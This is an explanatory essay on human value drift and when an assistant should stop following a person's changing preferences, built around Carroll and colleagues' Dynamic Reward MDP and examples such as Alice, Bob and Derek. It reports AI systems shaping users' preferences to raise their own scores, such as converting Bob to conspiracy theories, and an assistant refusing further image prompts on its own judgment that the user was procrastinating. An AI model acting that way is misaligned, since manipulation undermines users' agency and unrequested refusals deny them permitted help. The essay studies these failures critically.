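# Human value drift and when an aligned AI should stop following a person's changing preferences

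## What it means for an AI to follow a person whose preferences change

Human value drift is the change of a person's values over time, often slow and often in a direction the person never chose. It matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, because most alignment methods build a model of what someone wants and train a system to satisfy it as if those wants were fixed. But people's wants change when they recover from illnesses, lose their faith, have children, get bored, or are misled by salesmen. An assistant that serves one person for years has to go along with some of these changes and hold back on others, and there is no agreed rule for deciding which to follow.

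*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

When Alice asks for a dinner she earlier told her assistant to refuse, the assistant has to decide which instruction to follow. She gave the earlier one because she foresaw this request, so giving in would make it pointless. But people are allowed to change their minds about dinner, and her doctor may have given her the all-clear yesterday without the assistant knowing.

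Carroll and colleagues then make the case harder. Suppose the developer trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned in training that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating badly, but she feels no guilt and is satisfied. This "final Alice" endorses everything the assistant did, though "initial Alice" would have been horrified by it. Final Alice's approval is weak evidence that the assistant served her well, because the assistant helped to produce that approval. Carroll and colleagues write θ (theta) for a person's cognitive state, which is everything in her that affects how she evaluates an outcome at a given time, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Their formal model of changing preferences starts from the fact that the two Alices differ in θ, so the same burger can score well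 under one θ and badly under the other.

*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects public accounts of assistants that used a person's history against a present request. One programmer, who hoped to work out a project's architecture unaided, began by telling an assistant not to supply finished code. Some time afterwards the same person requested a whole class (a self-contained block of a program), and was delighted when the assistant declined. Another user asked for one more image prompt after several "final" attempts, and the assistant concluded that the user was procrastinating and refused. Yang distinguishes the two cases by authorisation, since the programmer had set the rule but the second assistant made up its own. Alice's case is harder than the programmer's because she also set her own rule but has now explicitly revoked it.

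Current models handle this situation differently. Yang had six of them advise a simulated executive over ten rounds about an employee the executive had removed. The executive then asked for a letter or announcement that contradicted the position they had reached together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in 4 of 45 runs and GPT-5.5 in all 45. Without the earlier conversation, the five models that Yang retested wrote it every time. When the executive instead asked for an opinion, 268 of 270 responses took a position based on the earlier conversation. So nearly all the models could draw on the history, but they differed in whether it stopped them from following an instruction. Developers have therefore released models that would treat Alice differently, probably without deliberately choosing how they should treat her.

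### The terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which someone prefers X to Y. An assistant works with a ranking of options that the person states or shows in choice, such as tea over coffee at breakfast. A value is a more general and lasting standard from which many preferences follow. Someone who values health tends to prefer the stairs to the lift and an early night to a late one. The distinction matters because a ranking alone doesn't include the reasons behind it, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue at length in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. Two people may both prefer the train to the plane, one out of fear and the other for the sake of the climate. An assistant that has only the ranking can't predict how either would feel about an electric plane.

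A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes. Alice's first instruction seems to express a meta-preference too, which is perhaps why it seems to matter more than an ordinary food order.

Tracking means updating the AI's model of a person's preferences as they change, and acting on the updated model. A friend who stops booking steakhouses after hearing that you have become a vegetarian is tracking you. An acceptable change is one the AI should follow, such as a retired accountant's loss of interest in tax law. Harmful drift is a sudden or gradual change that the AI should not simply follow, though it may ask about the change, wait, or comply in part. An example is a man who used to bet on the occasional horse and, after a year of bonus offers from an online casino, now stakes his rent. A stopping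 rule is a condition under which the AI stops updating on, or acting on, the person's newest preferences. A friend who takes your car keys at eight applies a stopping rule by refusing to return them at midnight if you are drunk.

A rule for when to stop following a person's changing preferences is of little use to an AI that can't track them, and current systems track them badly. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) uses six-month conversation histories generated for simulated users whose preferences change after life events. One user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, and then prefers direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but never states the new preference. All 25 models tested chose the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers, and the best model answered 52.8% of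 the questions correctly. The benchmark keeps only hard questions, so the bias towards outdated preferences is better evidence of poor tracking than the low scores are. For two of the newest models, adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 points, so some of their errors came from failing to infer the change from what the user had said.

### Changed preferences with unchanged values

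Much of what looks like a change in values is a change in something else, such as beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may well drop the preference, though she wants good teeth as much as before. By contrast, when someone grows tired of one brand of mustard and starts to like another better, no new fact about mustard explains the change.

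Even in the mustard case, an assistant has to guess at the person's new preferences. Suppose the old ranking was A over B over C, and the person now likes C better than A. The new ranking might be C, A, B or C, B, A, and the assistant can't tell which from the reported change. Likewise, it can't tell from "I want fast food again" whether Alice has also stopped caring about sleep and exercise.

Circumstances can also temporarily change what a person wants or does. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark for personalised assistants, separates enduring preferences from short-term intents, which are tied to a trip, event, purchase or medical consultation and may expire with it. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) describes an employee who values honesty but follows her manager's instruction to withhold information from a client during negotiations. An assistant would be wrong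 to conclude that she had stopped valuing honesty, because people tend to return to acting on their values over longer periods.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that bodily states such as hunger and arousal reliably alter how impatient people are and how they judge risk. If Alice skips dinner and sends her request at eleven at night, her θ will differ from what it was at the clinic, even though her values may not have changed.

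To calibrate their benchmark, Li and colleagues measured how often events in people's lives change what they want. Over 13 weeks, 160 people named experiences they had planned and rated six preferences that each experience might affect, before the event and again about two weeks later. For only 17.5% of the 470 usable events, between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Two weeks is too short a time to know whether these shifts would last.

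The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable underlying preferences, plus changes in prices, income and information, can account for addiction, fashion, habit and the effects of advertising. If they were right, an assistant would only need to keep its facts accurate, and harmful value drift would not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on this view, since models that attribute every preference change to a change in belief work only under fairly strong constraints. Information can also change a person's values without being evidence about what she values. For example, news of a friend's death can end her taste for parties without giving her any evidence about parties. She has both gained information and changed her values, so a designer can't separate the two kinds of change by checking whether she received new information.

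### Why "her current values" is not a ready-made target

One possible fix is for the assistant to serve the values Alice holds now rather than her requests, which assumes that she already has a complete set of values it could discover.

Alice's values don't settle every choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a materially secure one without political freedoms. She may be unable to rank the two without being indifferent between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes gaps that more knowledge or reflection would close in exactly one way, gaps that could close in several ways, and gaps that nothing will close. The second kind is the risky one for an assistant. If it nudges Alice toward one way of closing such a gap, it adds to her values rather than discovering them, and the result will later look just like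 something she had believed all along.

People's values also change through experience, and for good reasons. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that anchoring someone to her current values may prevent the transformative experiences through which values often change. Becoming a parent is the usual example. A childless person's present values are poor evidence of what she will care about once she has a child, and an assistant that steered her away from anything likely to change them might not be helping her.

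Asking Alice doesn't get around this, since people form some of their preferences while answering. Kanwal and Tran point to experiments in which people favour a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read the equivalent mortality rate. Answers also vary with whether people choose between options, rate them or price them. The assistant picks the wording of its question, and Alice might well give opposite answers on the same evening to "Do you still care about your health?" and "Would you like me to stop bothering you about food?"

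### Extrapolated volition and the ten thousand years

If the assistant shouldn't aim at Alice's current values, perhaps it should aim at her extrapolated values, meaning what she *would* want after more knowledge and reflection. The idea entered AI alignment largely through Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In one of its examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would honour his decision but would not get him the diamond, and Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B. The essay then proposes that a very powerful AI should do for humanity what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. The last condition covers meta-preferences. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, Yudkowsky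 would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

Yudkowsky saw that such extrapolation could go too far, and proposed "distance" as a measure of how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. The distance is short for Box B and long for a wish that Fred would not understand at all. On this account, a human friend trying to help should not extrapolate past the point where Fred would readily agree, and should accept Fred's decision if he has heard the argument and still disagrees. Yudkowsky added something close to an early stopping rule for the AI. When the extrapolation becomes too unpredictable or self-contradictory, the system should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

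Extrapolation works best where Alice is misinformed or hasn't thought things through. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that it fails when preferences change by drift, by deliberate choice, or by adaptation to an oppressive or addictive environment, because the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith doubts that an idealised self can serve as an authoritative standard. There are many ways to idealise a person, they may give different answers, and choosing among them already requires values.

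An AI might follow a person's changing preferences in two settings, which call for different safeguards. In the first, a living person changes over years while the assistant acts on her behalf every day. She can object, and her friends can notice that something seems wrong, but the assistant has little evidence about why she changed. In the second, a simulated or idealised version of a person reflects for a very long time, and others act on the conclusions. The system's designers choose the starting conditions and could run several copies to see whether they agree, but the simulated person may have lost most of the ordinary contact that keeps people recognisable to themselves.

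The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong warned about the second setting by asking what would happen if he let a copy of himself think for ten thousand years. Proposals of this kind tend to rely on thinking to solve a specific problem while ignoring that it can also change the thinker's values. Armstrong thought it would be much safer to have ten copies of himself spend a subjective week each on ten theorems than to do whatever a copy concluded after ten thousand years of moral philosophy.

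Wei Dai, who has written on value drift for many years, asked why anyone had to solve this now, and whether the copy could instead spend its first few years working out how to guard against drift during the rest. Dai was more worried that a person thinking alone would probably go mad within a few years, which makes the social arrangements at the start the urgent problem. Armstrong answered that he had already found faults in such schemes that other people had not expected, and that he barely trusted himself to find the remaining ones from inside. He said he would expect to fail if he had to keep his own values steady with only the simulation's resources.

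It makes sense to let the copy work on the problem, as Dai suggests. But someone outside still has to decide who goes in, how they interact and when they may change the rules, as Dai also pointed out, and a bad start could spoil the group before it found a solution. *Values determined by “stopping” properties* makes a related formal argument that a process with only local stopping criteria has no limit on how far it can wander. Armstrong's worry also applies to the living Alice, who may talk to her assistant every day for thirty years, even though she won't think for ten thousand.

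### What a designer has to settle

The problem divides into five questions for any assistant, including Alice's. Their order matters because the answer to an early question can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Is the change real? One request late at night may be hunger, a joke or a bad day.
2. What caused it? A doctor's all-clear, a depression, an advertising campaign and the assistant's own soothing remarks could all end in the same order for fries. The evidence can be ambiguous even under study conditions. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports people whose moral decisions drew on fewer features of the scenarios in later sessions, and this could mean that they had stopped deliberating or that they had made up their minds.
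3. How far has it gone? That requires an anchor, an earlier set of preferences to measure from, and some way to compare one burger a month with giving up on her health.
4. Who judges it? The candidates include Alice as she was, Alice as she is, Alice as she might be after reflection, her doctor, someone she named in advance, and the assistant.
5. What follows? The assistant could refuse, order the food, order it and remind her of what she once asked, wait until morning, or call someone, and each of these does a different kind of damage if the earlier answers were wrong.

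## Why always following and never following both fail

Two simple rules would let a designer skip most of these questions. An assistant could always follow Alice's changing preferences and serve whatever she wants now, or it could never follow them and keep serving what she wanted when they first met. When Alice orders fast food, the always-follow assistant places the order and the never-follow assistant refuses, and neither has to find out why she changed her mind.

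Developers already build AI systems that never follow a person's changing preferences and systems that always do. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, some alignment methods target a fixed set of values or behaviours, while personalised assistants target whatever preferences they currently infer.

### A model of a person who can change

Researchers usually describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, the AI takes an action, the state of the world changes, and a reward function gives the step a score. The AI looks for a policy (a way of choosing actions) that maximizes the expected total score. The reward function represents what the person wants, and it stays the same throughout.

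Carroll and colleagues replace this with the Dynamic Reward MDP, in which the person's cognitive state θ can change along with the world. It has five parts:

- $S$, the states the world can be in.
- $\Theta$, the cognitive states the person can be in.
- $A$, the actions open to the AI.
- $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$, the probability that the world moves to $s'$ and the person to $\theta'$ when the AI takes action $a$ in world $s$ with a person in state $\theta$.
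- $R_\theta(s, a, s')$, a separate reward function for each θ, which gives the score that a person in that state would assign to the step.

A person in one cognitive state can score steps that happen while she is in another. For example, Alice can score tonight's burger from her state at the clinic or from her state tonight. The model includes both scores but no rule for choosing between them.

Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function in a given state as whatever the best available preference-learning method would output if applied to her then, so it reflects passing moods as well as values.

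Their main example is a man called Bob. At each step an AI either shows him conspiracy theories or leaves him alone. If it shows him some, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it leaves him alone, he is his original self at the next step. The two Bobs score the AI's actions like this:

| | AI leaves Bob alone | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
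| Bob the believer | −100 | +100 |

Before he becomes a believer, Bob wants the AI never to show him this material, even if he later comes to believe. Once he believes, he wants the AI always to show it to him, even if he later stops believing.

Carroll and colleagues call such a problem normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is best by the standards of every θ the person could reach. In symbols, let $V_\theta(\pi)$ be the total score that policy π can be expected to earn when a person in state θ scores every step. The problem is ambiguous if no policy π satisfies

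$$V_\theta(\pi) \ge V_\theta(\pi') \quad \text{for every policy } \pi' \text{ and every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

Bob's case is ambiguous because "never show" is best for one Bob and "always show" is best for the other.

### Three ways to keep score

To get a definite answer from the model, a designer has to specify whose scores count at each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing this, and three correspond to the simple rules. In the formulas below, the AI acts for $H$ steps, numbered from 0 to $H-1$. The person is in state $\theta_t$ at step $t$, and $r_\theta(t)$ is the score someone in state $\theta$ gives step $t$.

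The real-time reward objective takes each moment's score from the person as she is at that moment:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = r_{\theta_0}(0) + r_{\theta_1}(1) + \dots + r_{\theta_{H-1}}(H-1)$$

This is the most natural way to formalize always following. It is appealing because the person who lives through a moment seems to be the right one to judge it.

The final reward objective is a retrospective version of always following. It takes every score from the person as she is at the end, so her newest preferences also apply to everything that came before:

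$$U_{\text{final}} = r_{\theta_H}(0) + r_{\theta_H}(1) + \dots + r_{\theta_H}(H-1)$$

The thought behind it is that people's judgement generally improves with time, so hindsight should be the best guide.

The initial reward objective is never following. It takes every score from the person the AI first met:

$$U_{\text{IR}} = r_{\theta_0}(0) + r_{\theta_0}(1) + \dots + r_{\theta_0}(H-1)$$

Under some simplifying assumptions, each objective resembles an existing way of training AI. Training a recommender system to maximise clicks over time is close to real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences when she clicks. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is close to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Learning a model of someone's preferences once, and then using that model to train an AI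 over long conversations, is close to initial reward.

Carroll and colleagues argue that changing the notation doesn't solve the problem. A designer could treat θ as one more fact about the world and write a single reward function that depends on it. If that function scores each step by the current θ, it is the same as real-time reward. If it doesn't, the designer still has to choose which θ to use for scoring.

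### Bob under each objective

The table gives the totals for two plans that both start with the original Bob. The AI either leaves him alone at every step or shows him conspiracy theories at every step.

| Steps | Real-time: alone / show | Final: alone / show | Initial: alone / show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / −100 | 10 / 100 | 10 / −100 |
| 2 | 20 / 0 | 20 / 200 | 20 / −200 |
| 3 | 30 / 100 | 30 / 300 | 30 / −300 |

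Under real-time reward, the original Bob scores the first exposure at −100. By the second exposure he is a believer and scores it at +100, which cancels the first. Leaving him alone for two steps would have yielded 20, so converting him is slightly worse. Over three steps, converting him yields 100 and leaving him alone yields 30, so the best policy is to convert him. The gap keeps growing because the −100 occurs only once, while every later exposure adds 100. At one recommendation a day for a year, converting him yields 36,300 and leaving him alone yields 3,650.

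Final reward gives a worse result because the AI doesn't have to plan ahead. A single exposure makes Bob a believer, and he then scores that exposure in hindsight at +100. The original Bob's −100 is not counted. Kanwal and Tran argue more generally that if alignment means only satisfying expressed preferences, nobody can tell a system that respects people's agency from one that gets their approval by shaping what they want.

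Initial reward, which never follows Bob's changes, fixes this only if the AI first met the original Bob. Every exposure then loses 100 points, however his preferences later change, so the AI leaves him alone. If it first met him as a believer, every exposure earns 100 points, and the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely. In this model, Bob would recover after one step if the AI stopped, but under this policy it never stops. Even if he recovered by accident, the AI would convert him again, although he would now hate the idea.

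### Derek's poetry

Even an AI that serves a person's initial preferences can have a reason to change them, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he'll find that he dislikes the life.

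An assistant that serves Derek's initial preferences encourages him to write. Derek becomes a poet and turns against poetry, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his life is going well by his initial preferences. Derek now gives his life a score of −10 for every step he remains a poet. The objective doesn't limit how low this score can go, so it is easy to construct examples in which the new Derek is arbitrarily miserable.

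Someone might side with the original Derek because he accepted that he might be unhappy. People do choose hard lives and expect their friends to hold them to that choice. The case is troubling because the person who suffers no longer has the ambition that would have made the suffering worthwhile.

Carroll and colleagues give another example of the same problem with smaller stakes, though they admit it is less plausible. Charlie always drinks one unit of water less than he aims to, so when he aims for two a day, he drinks one. An assistant that serves this aim can get him to drink two by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. This raises his score from −1 to 0 by his original standard, but by his new standard the same day scores −5.

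Always following works better for Derek. Under real-time reward the assistant leaves him alone, which Carroll and colleagues regard as the right outcome. Under final reward the best plan is to encourage Derek until the last step and then stop, presumably so that his ambition returns in time for him to approve of the poetry. But the real-time reward that spares Derek also leads the assistant to convert Bob, and using initial reward to protect Bob would make Derek miserable.

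### What can be said for always following

The best argument for always following is that people have authority over their own choices. Alice is an adult, it is her dinner, and she is the one eating it now. It isn't obvious why her self from last spring, or a machine acting for that earlier self, should have a standing right to overrule her. An assistant that doubts her current wishes will also sometimes be wrong about them, and each mistake leaves her arguing with her own software about what she wants.

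Some defenders of real-time reward might accept the result in Bob's case. If the numbers are right, Bob gains far more from being a believer than he loses in becoming one, so an AI that converts him benefits him. Carroll and colleagues reply that this argument needs two contested assumptions. One is that a person's good over time is the sum of his good at each moment. The other is that a point on the original Bob's scale is worth the same as a point on the believer's, which is hard to establish when both scales are estimated from what each version of Bob reports.

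The original Bob could try to prevent conversion by reporting a stronger objection to it. For a run of 100 steps, he would need to score the first exposure below −8,900 to make conversion not worthwhile. But the believer could then raise his own scores, and so on without end, so the scores would soon reflect how far each man is willing to exaggerate.

Maximizing real-time reward can go against a person's wishes even when those wishes never change. Suppose a person can be calm or excited. When calm, he gives the AI 5 points for doing nothing and 0 for intervening. When excited, he gives 25 for doing nothing and 20 for intervening. He always prefers that the AI do nothing, so there is no ambiguity about what it should do. But intervening makes him excited, which raises all his scores by 20 points. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15 points, while intervening twice and then stopping earns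 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI therefore intervenes, so the total doesn't seem to measure what he wants.

The argument from authority still supports a presumption that what a person says now should be followed unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. It also supports letting Derek quit, but not accepting Bob's approval without question when the AI produced it.

### What can be said for never following

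Never following a person's changing preferences is attractive as a protection against manipulation. If the AI's score depends only on what Bob wanted at the start, it gains no points by talking him into wanting something easier. Alice also seemed to be asking for this when she told her assistant to refuse her future requests.

An assistant that never updates keeps following the preferences a person had when they first met, which is an arbitrary point in the person's life. Many eleven-year-olds would object to going through adolescence, and an assistant that met a child at eleven and never updated would act on that objection for life. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose developer learns a user's preferences at the outset, when the user still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may then encourage those patterns, even if the user would have come to question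 them on his own. Such lock-in is hardest on people who seek help because they want to change.

Locking in a person's initial preferences can mean actively obstructing them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot helping a person play Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The player can put onions in pots or deliver finished soups on plates, and doing either job makes them like it more. At first the player cares only about plates. Walking back from a far corner, they notice that they could carry an onion to the pot with almost no extra effort and raise the team's score. That one onion would leave them liking both jobs equally, so a robot that serves their initial preferences has a reason to block them. A robot that serves real-time reward has a reason to block the plates instead. Each soup needs three onions and only one plate, so a player who has learned to love onions will enjoy the game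 more.

An assistant can also keep a person's values from changing without obstructing him. Suppose it recommends hobbies by matching them to what a man already likes. He never hears about the choir that would have changed him, and he has no way of noticing the omission. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value collapse" for a related process, in which an explicit measure of what we care about, such as a grade average, narrows our attention until we stop noticing what the measure leaves out. An assistant's fixed model of a person is such a measure, and a capable assistant will apply it more consistently than any human adviser would. John Stuart Mill's case for liberty also applies here, because people have often been wrong about what is worth wanting and need the freedom to find out.

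Never following changed preferences fails as a policy, but its idea of a standard that the AI can't rewrite is still useful. An assistant can keep a record of what Alice wanted last spring and compare her present wishes with it, without having to follow the old ones.

### Why learning the preferences again doesn't cure lock-in

An obvious fix is to update the model from time to time. For example, the assistant could learn Alice's preferences every January and serve those until the next January.

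Carroll and colleagues analyze an extreme version in which the AI consults the person's current preferences at every step, plans as if they will never change, and takes one action before consulting them again. This helps Derek, because the AI stops encouraging him as soon as he dislikes being a poet, though it will presumably start again if his old ambition returns after he quits. It doesn't help Bob, because at each update he says he wants more conspiracy theories and the AI supplies them.

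Updating releases Derek because he objects to his new life and asks for release. Bob is content with his, so he gives the same answer at every update, and the AI can't tell from his answers that anything is wrong. Updating does help Bob if something else shakes his beliefs and the next update comes before he relapses, since the AI will then leave him alone instead of converting him again. But that depends on luck, and longer gaps between updates have their own disadvantages for people whose preferences have changed for good reasons.

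### Should people's values be left to drift?

Some writers on AI and ethics think the worry about drift is mistaken. On their view, a person values altruism because it has felt right in her circumstances and has become a habit. If her circumstances change and the habit fades, she has adapted, and wanting to prevent this is only attachment to the present or fear of impermanence. They add that being unable to stay firm may protect young people from committing themselves too early. Most of us, they argue, would object if a racist movement arranged incentives to keep its members racist whatever they learned, so we should hesitate to do the same for altruists.

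The argument from circumstances would justify abandoning any value, because every value, including the value of not hurting people, has a history that could have gone differently. The argument also assumes that adapting to one's conditions is good, which a committed altruist has no particular reason to accept. And it treats very different kinds of change alike. Someone who changes her mind after hearing a good argument may be moving closer to what she would endorse on reflection, while someone whose outlook changes after a brain injury probably isn't.

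Most people want their values to change somewhat, and would worry about a forty-year-old who still had the values of a five-year-old. They also care how their values change, and would accept being changed by years of experience but not by secret hypnosis. An assistant that never follows a person's changing preferences ignores these wishes as completely as one that manipulates the person.

This still doesn't justify always following. "Let circumstances decide" is reasonable advice when nothing influencing a person has a stake in what they end up believing. Bob's circumstances include an AI that scores more points if he becomes a believer, so following that advice would let the AI's objective determine what he believes.

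### Bob and Diana

Carroll and colleagues argue that no formula can separate good preference changes from bad ones by looking at the scores a person gives. Their example is Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she is energised, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

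Those numbers are the same as Bob's, and so are the states, actions and transitions, so any objective that uses only these will produce the same policy for both. Yet many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and would at least consider letting it nudge Diana. Not everyone would, since she may have every right to stay on her couch. If those intuitions are right, an objective of this kind that gives the correct answer for one of them must give the wrong answer for the other.

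One could object that the cases look the same only because the model leaves out what makes them different. Carroll and colleagues partly concede this, but doubt that anyone could elicit all the relevant facts and put them into a person's reward function. A stopping rule can instead treat those facts as evidence separate from the reward function. Similarly, *Moral Change or Noise?* recommends understanding the mechanism behind a change in moral preferences before deciding whether an AI should take account of it. For Bob and Diana, that means looking at what the AI did to them and whether they could have resisted it, neither of which appears in their scores.

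## Why a single contradiction is not a signal, and how to detect a lasting change

Before an assistant can ask what changed Bob or Diana, it has to know that they have changed. The simplest test is to wait for a contradiction, but this is unreliable. Suppose Alice said last spring that she wanted no fast food, and tonight she orders some. An assistant using this test would stop updating on her newest preferences. The test needs only a record of her answers and no theory of what she values. But most people would contradict an earlier answer within weeks without having changed, and some could change almost completely without ever doing so.

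### How often people contradict themselves

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (AAAI 2026), researchers from Duke and Carnegie Mellon measured how steady people's moral choices are. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They were given eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, drinking before diagnosis and the extra years of life a transplant would bring. Each session had 60 of these choices, and sessions were about two days apart. Of the 1,410 participants, the researchers analysed the 404 who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

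Six of the choices came back twice in every session, with the facts reordered and the patients sometimes swapped so that people wouldn't recognise them. Two were easy, because seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, two facts favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the hardest two, four facts favoured each patient. The researchers treated the answer a person gave most often as her usual answer and counted how often she departed from it. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often on the harder choices.

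Suppose an assistant knows Alice's usual answers to 20 questions and asks them all again. If she departs from each usual answer with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one contradiction is

$$1 - (1-p)^{20}.$$

This is 71% when $p$ is 6% and 99% when $p$ is 20%. On average, the first false alarm arrives after 17 answers at the lower rate and after 5 at the higher. An assistant that doesn't know her usual answers, and compares one answer with another instead, does worse because either answer could be the unusual one. Two answers to the same question differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 11% at the lower rate and 32% at the higher. If it asks 20 questions twice each, the chance of at least one contradiction is 91% at the lower rate and almost 100% at the higher.

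Alice may well be more consistent about dinner than strangers are when answering hypothetical questions about kidneys, and her answers won't be independent. But even if only 1% of them departed from her usual preferences, she would trigger the rule after about 100 answers. The assistant would then keep acting on her old preferences, so under a rule of stopping at the first contradiction, it would soon no longer follow her at all.

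### Why the answers varied

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain all of this. People contradicted themselves more on choices that were close by their own standards and when they weighed more of the facts. They were also somewhat less consistent when they took longer to answer. Someone who always gives the kidney to the patient with more years to gain will hardly ever contradict herself, while someone who weighs all eight facts often will. The contradiction rule therefore applies most often to some of the people who think most carefully about their choices.

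The researchers also tested whether the reasons behind the answers had shifted. They fitted a separate statistical model to each session's 60 answers and used each model to predict the same 10,000 random choices. The further apart two of a person's sessions were, the less the models' predictions matched, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Noise alone would make the predictions differ, but it wouldn't make them differ more as the days passed, so there was probably some real change within about a week.

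When the sample was split at the median on both measures, 147 people had steady answers and steady models, 153 had neither, and 49 had steady answers but shifting models. The remaining 55 contradicted themselves but made the choices in much the same way each time, so an assistant would have gained nothing by dropping their old preferences.

The 153 people who were unsteady on both measures kept changing how much weight they gave each fact. Neural networks trained on individuals' answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for them than for the steadiest group. When networks were trained on one session and tested on later ones, their errors for these people rose with time in three out of four cases. A record of these people's preferences became less accurate within days, but that doesn't show that the newer answers were better.

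The researchers concluded that choices alone can't show why a person changed, and that AI developers need to collect people's reasons too. But reasons also have problems, since the participants with the steadiest answers named more facts as important than their choices seemed to reflect.

### Reversals produced by the question

Sometimes the contradiction comes from how the assistant asks. In a 1971 experiment, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered 173 students pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. One bet in each pair gave a high chance of a small win, and the other gave a lower chance of a large win. The students chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. 127 of them put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. If Alice's assistant learns some of her preferences from her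 choices and others from what she is willing to pay, it will find such contradictions even if nothing about her has changed.

A person's stated preference can also depend on when they are asked. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people plan to wait for a better reward when both rewards are far off, but prefer the earlier one as it gets close. Alice might want salad every morning and a burger every evening for ten years. She would contradict herself every day, even though her pattern of preferences stayed the same.

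People may not notice their own reversals, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. In 2012 the psychologists Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a paper survey of moral opinions. After people had marked how far they agreed with each statement, the experimenters secretly replaced two of the statements with their opposites, left the marks in place, and asked people to explain their answers. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one of the two changes, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier.

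A participant who defends a reversed answer hasn't necessarily changed her values, since she may go home and think exactly as before. But the experiment suggests that it is risky for an assistant to settle a contradiction by reading Alice's old answer back to her. If the record is wrong, she might defend it anyway, and the assistant would then have what looks like new evidence of a preference she never had.

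### Change without contradiction

The contradiction rule also misses changes. Stuart Armstrong (2018), in *Defining the ways human values are messy*, suspects that people can't detect most shifts in their own values, just as they can't detect most changes in their beliefs. A lawyer might start out defending tenants, take on a few landlords to pay the bills, and after fifteen years lobby against rent control. Her opinions would fit together well at any given time. Her assistant would never get conflicting answers to the same question, because its questions would change with her work, and it would have stopped asking which tenants to represent years earlier.

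People often have to contradict themselves to learn. In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), Armstrong considers someone who wants to be slim because he expects it to make him healthier, happier or more respected. If he gets slim and none of this follows, he has good reason to give up the goal. An assistant that stopped following his preferences when he contradicted himself would hold him to the diet after he had learned that it didn't give him what he wanted.

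### Living with contradictory values

Armstrong distinguishes several kinds of values that look alike in a record of answers. Values are *contradictory* when a person holds firm opinions that conflict, such as enjoying food and wanting to be thin. They are *underdefined* when she has no strong opinion and her answer depends on the wording. They are *changeable* when they shift over time, for example under social pressure or after a change of role. Only the last kind requires something to have happened to her. Armstrong sees no sharp line between contradictory and underdefined values, since a vague conflict becomes a contradiction as the opinions on each side get firmer.

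His proposal for contradictory values is to add them up. Let $w(v)$, between 0 and 1, be the weight a person gives to a value $v$, and let $e_v(R)$ be how strongly that value endorses a goal $R$. The AI then pursues

$$\sum_{R}\Big(\sum_{v} w(v)\,e_v(R)\Big)R,$$

so each goal counts in proportion to the support it gets from all her values together. A value that merely disapproves of a goal can cancel the goal's weight but can't make it negative. Someone who says "I'm not worried about my weight" is turning down the goal of slimness, but she isn't asking to get fatter.

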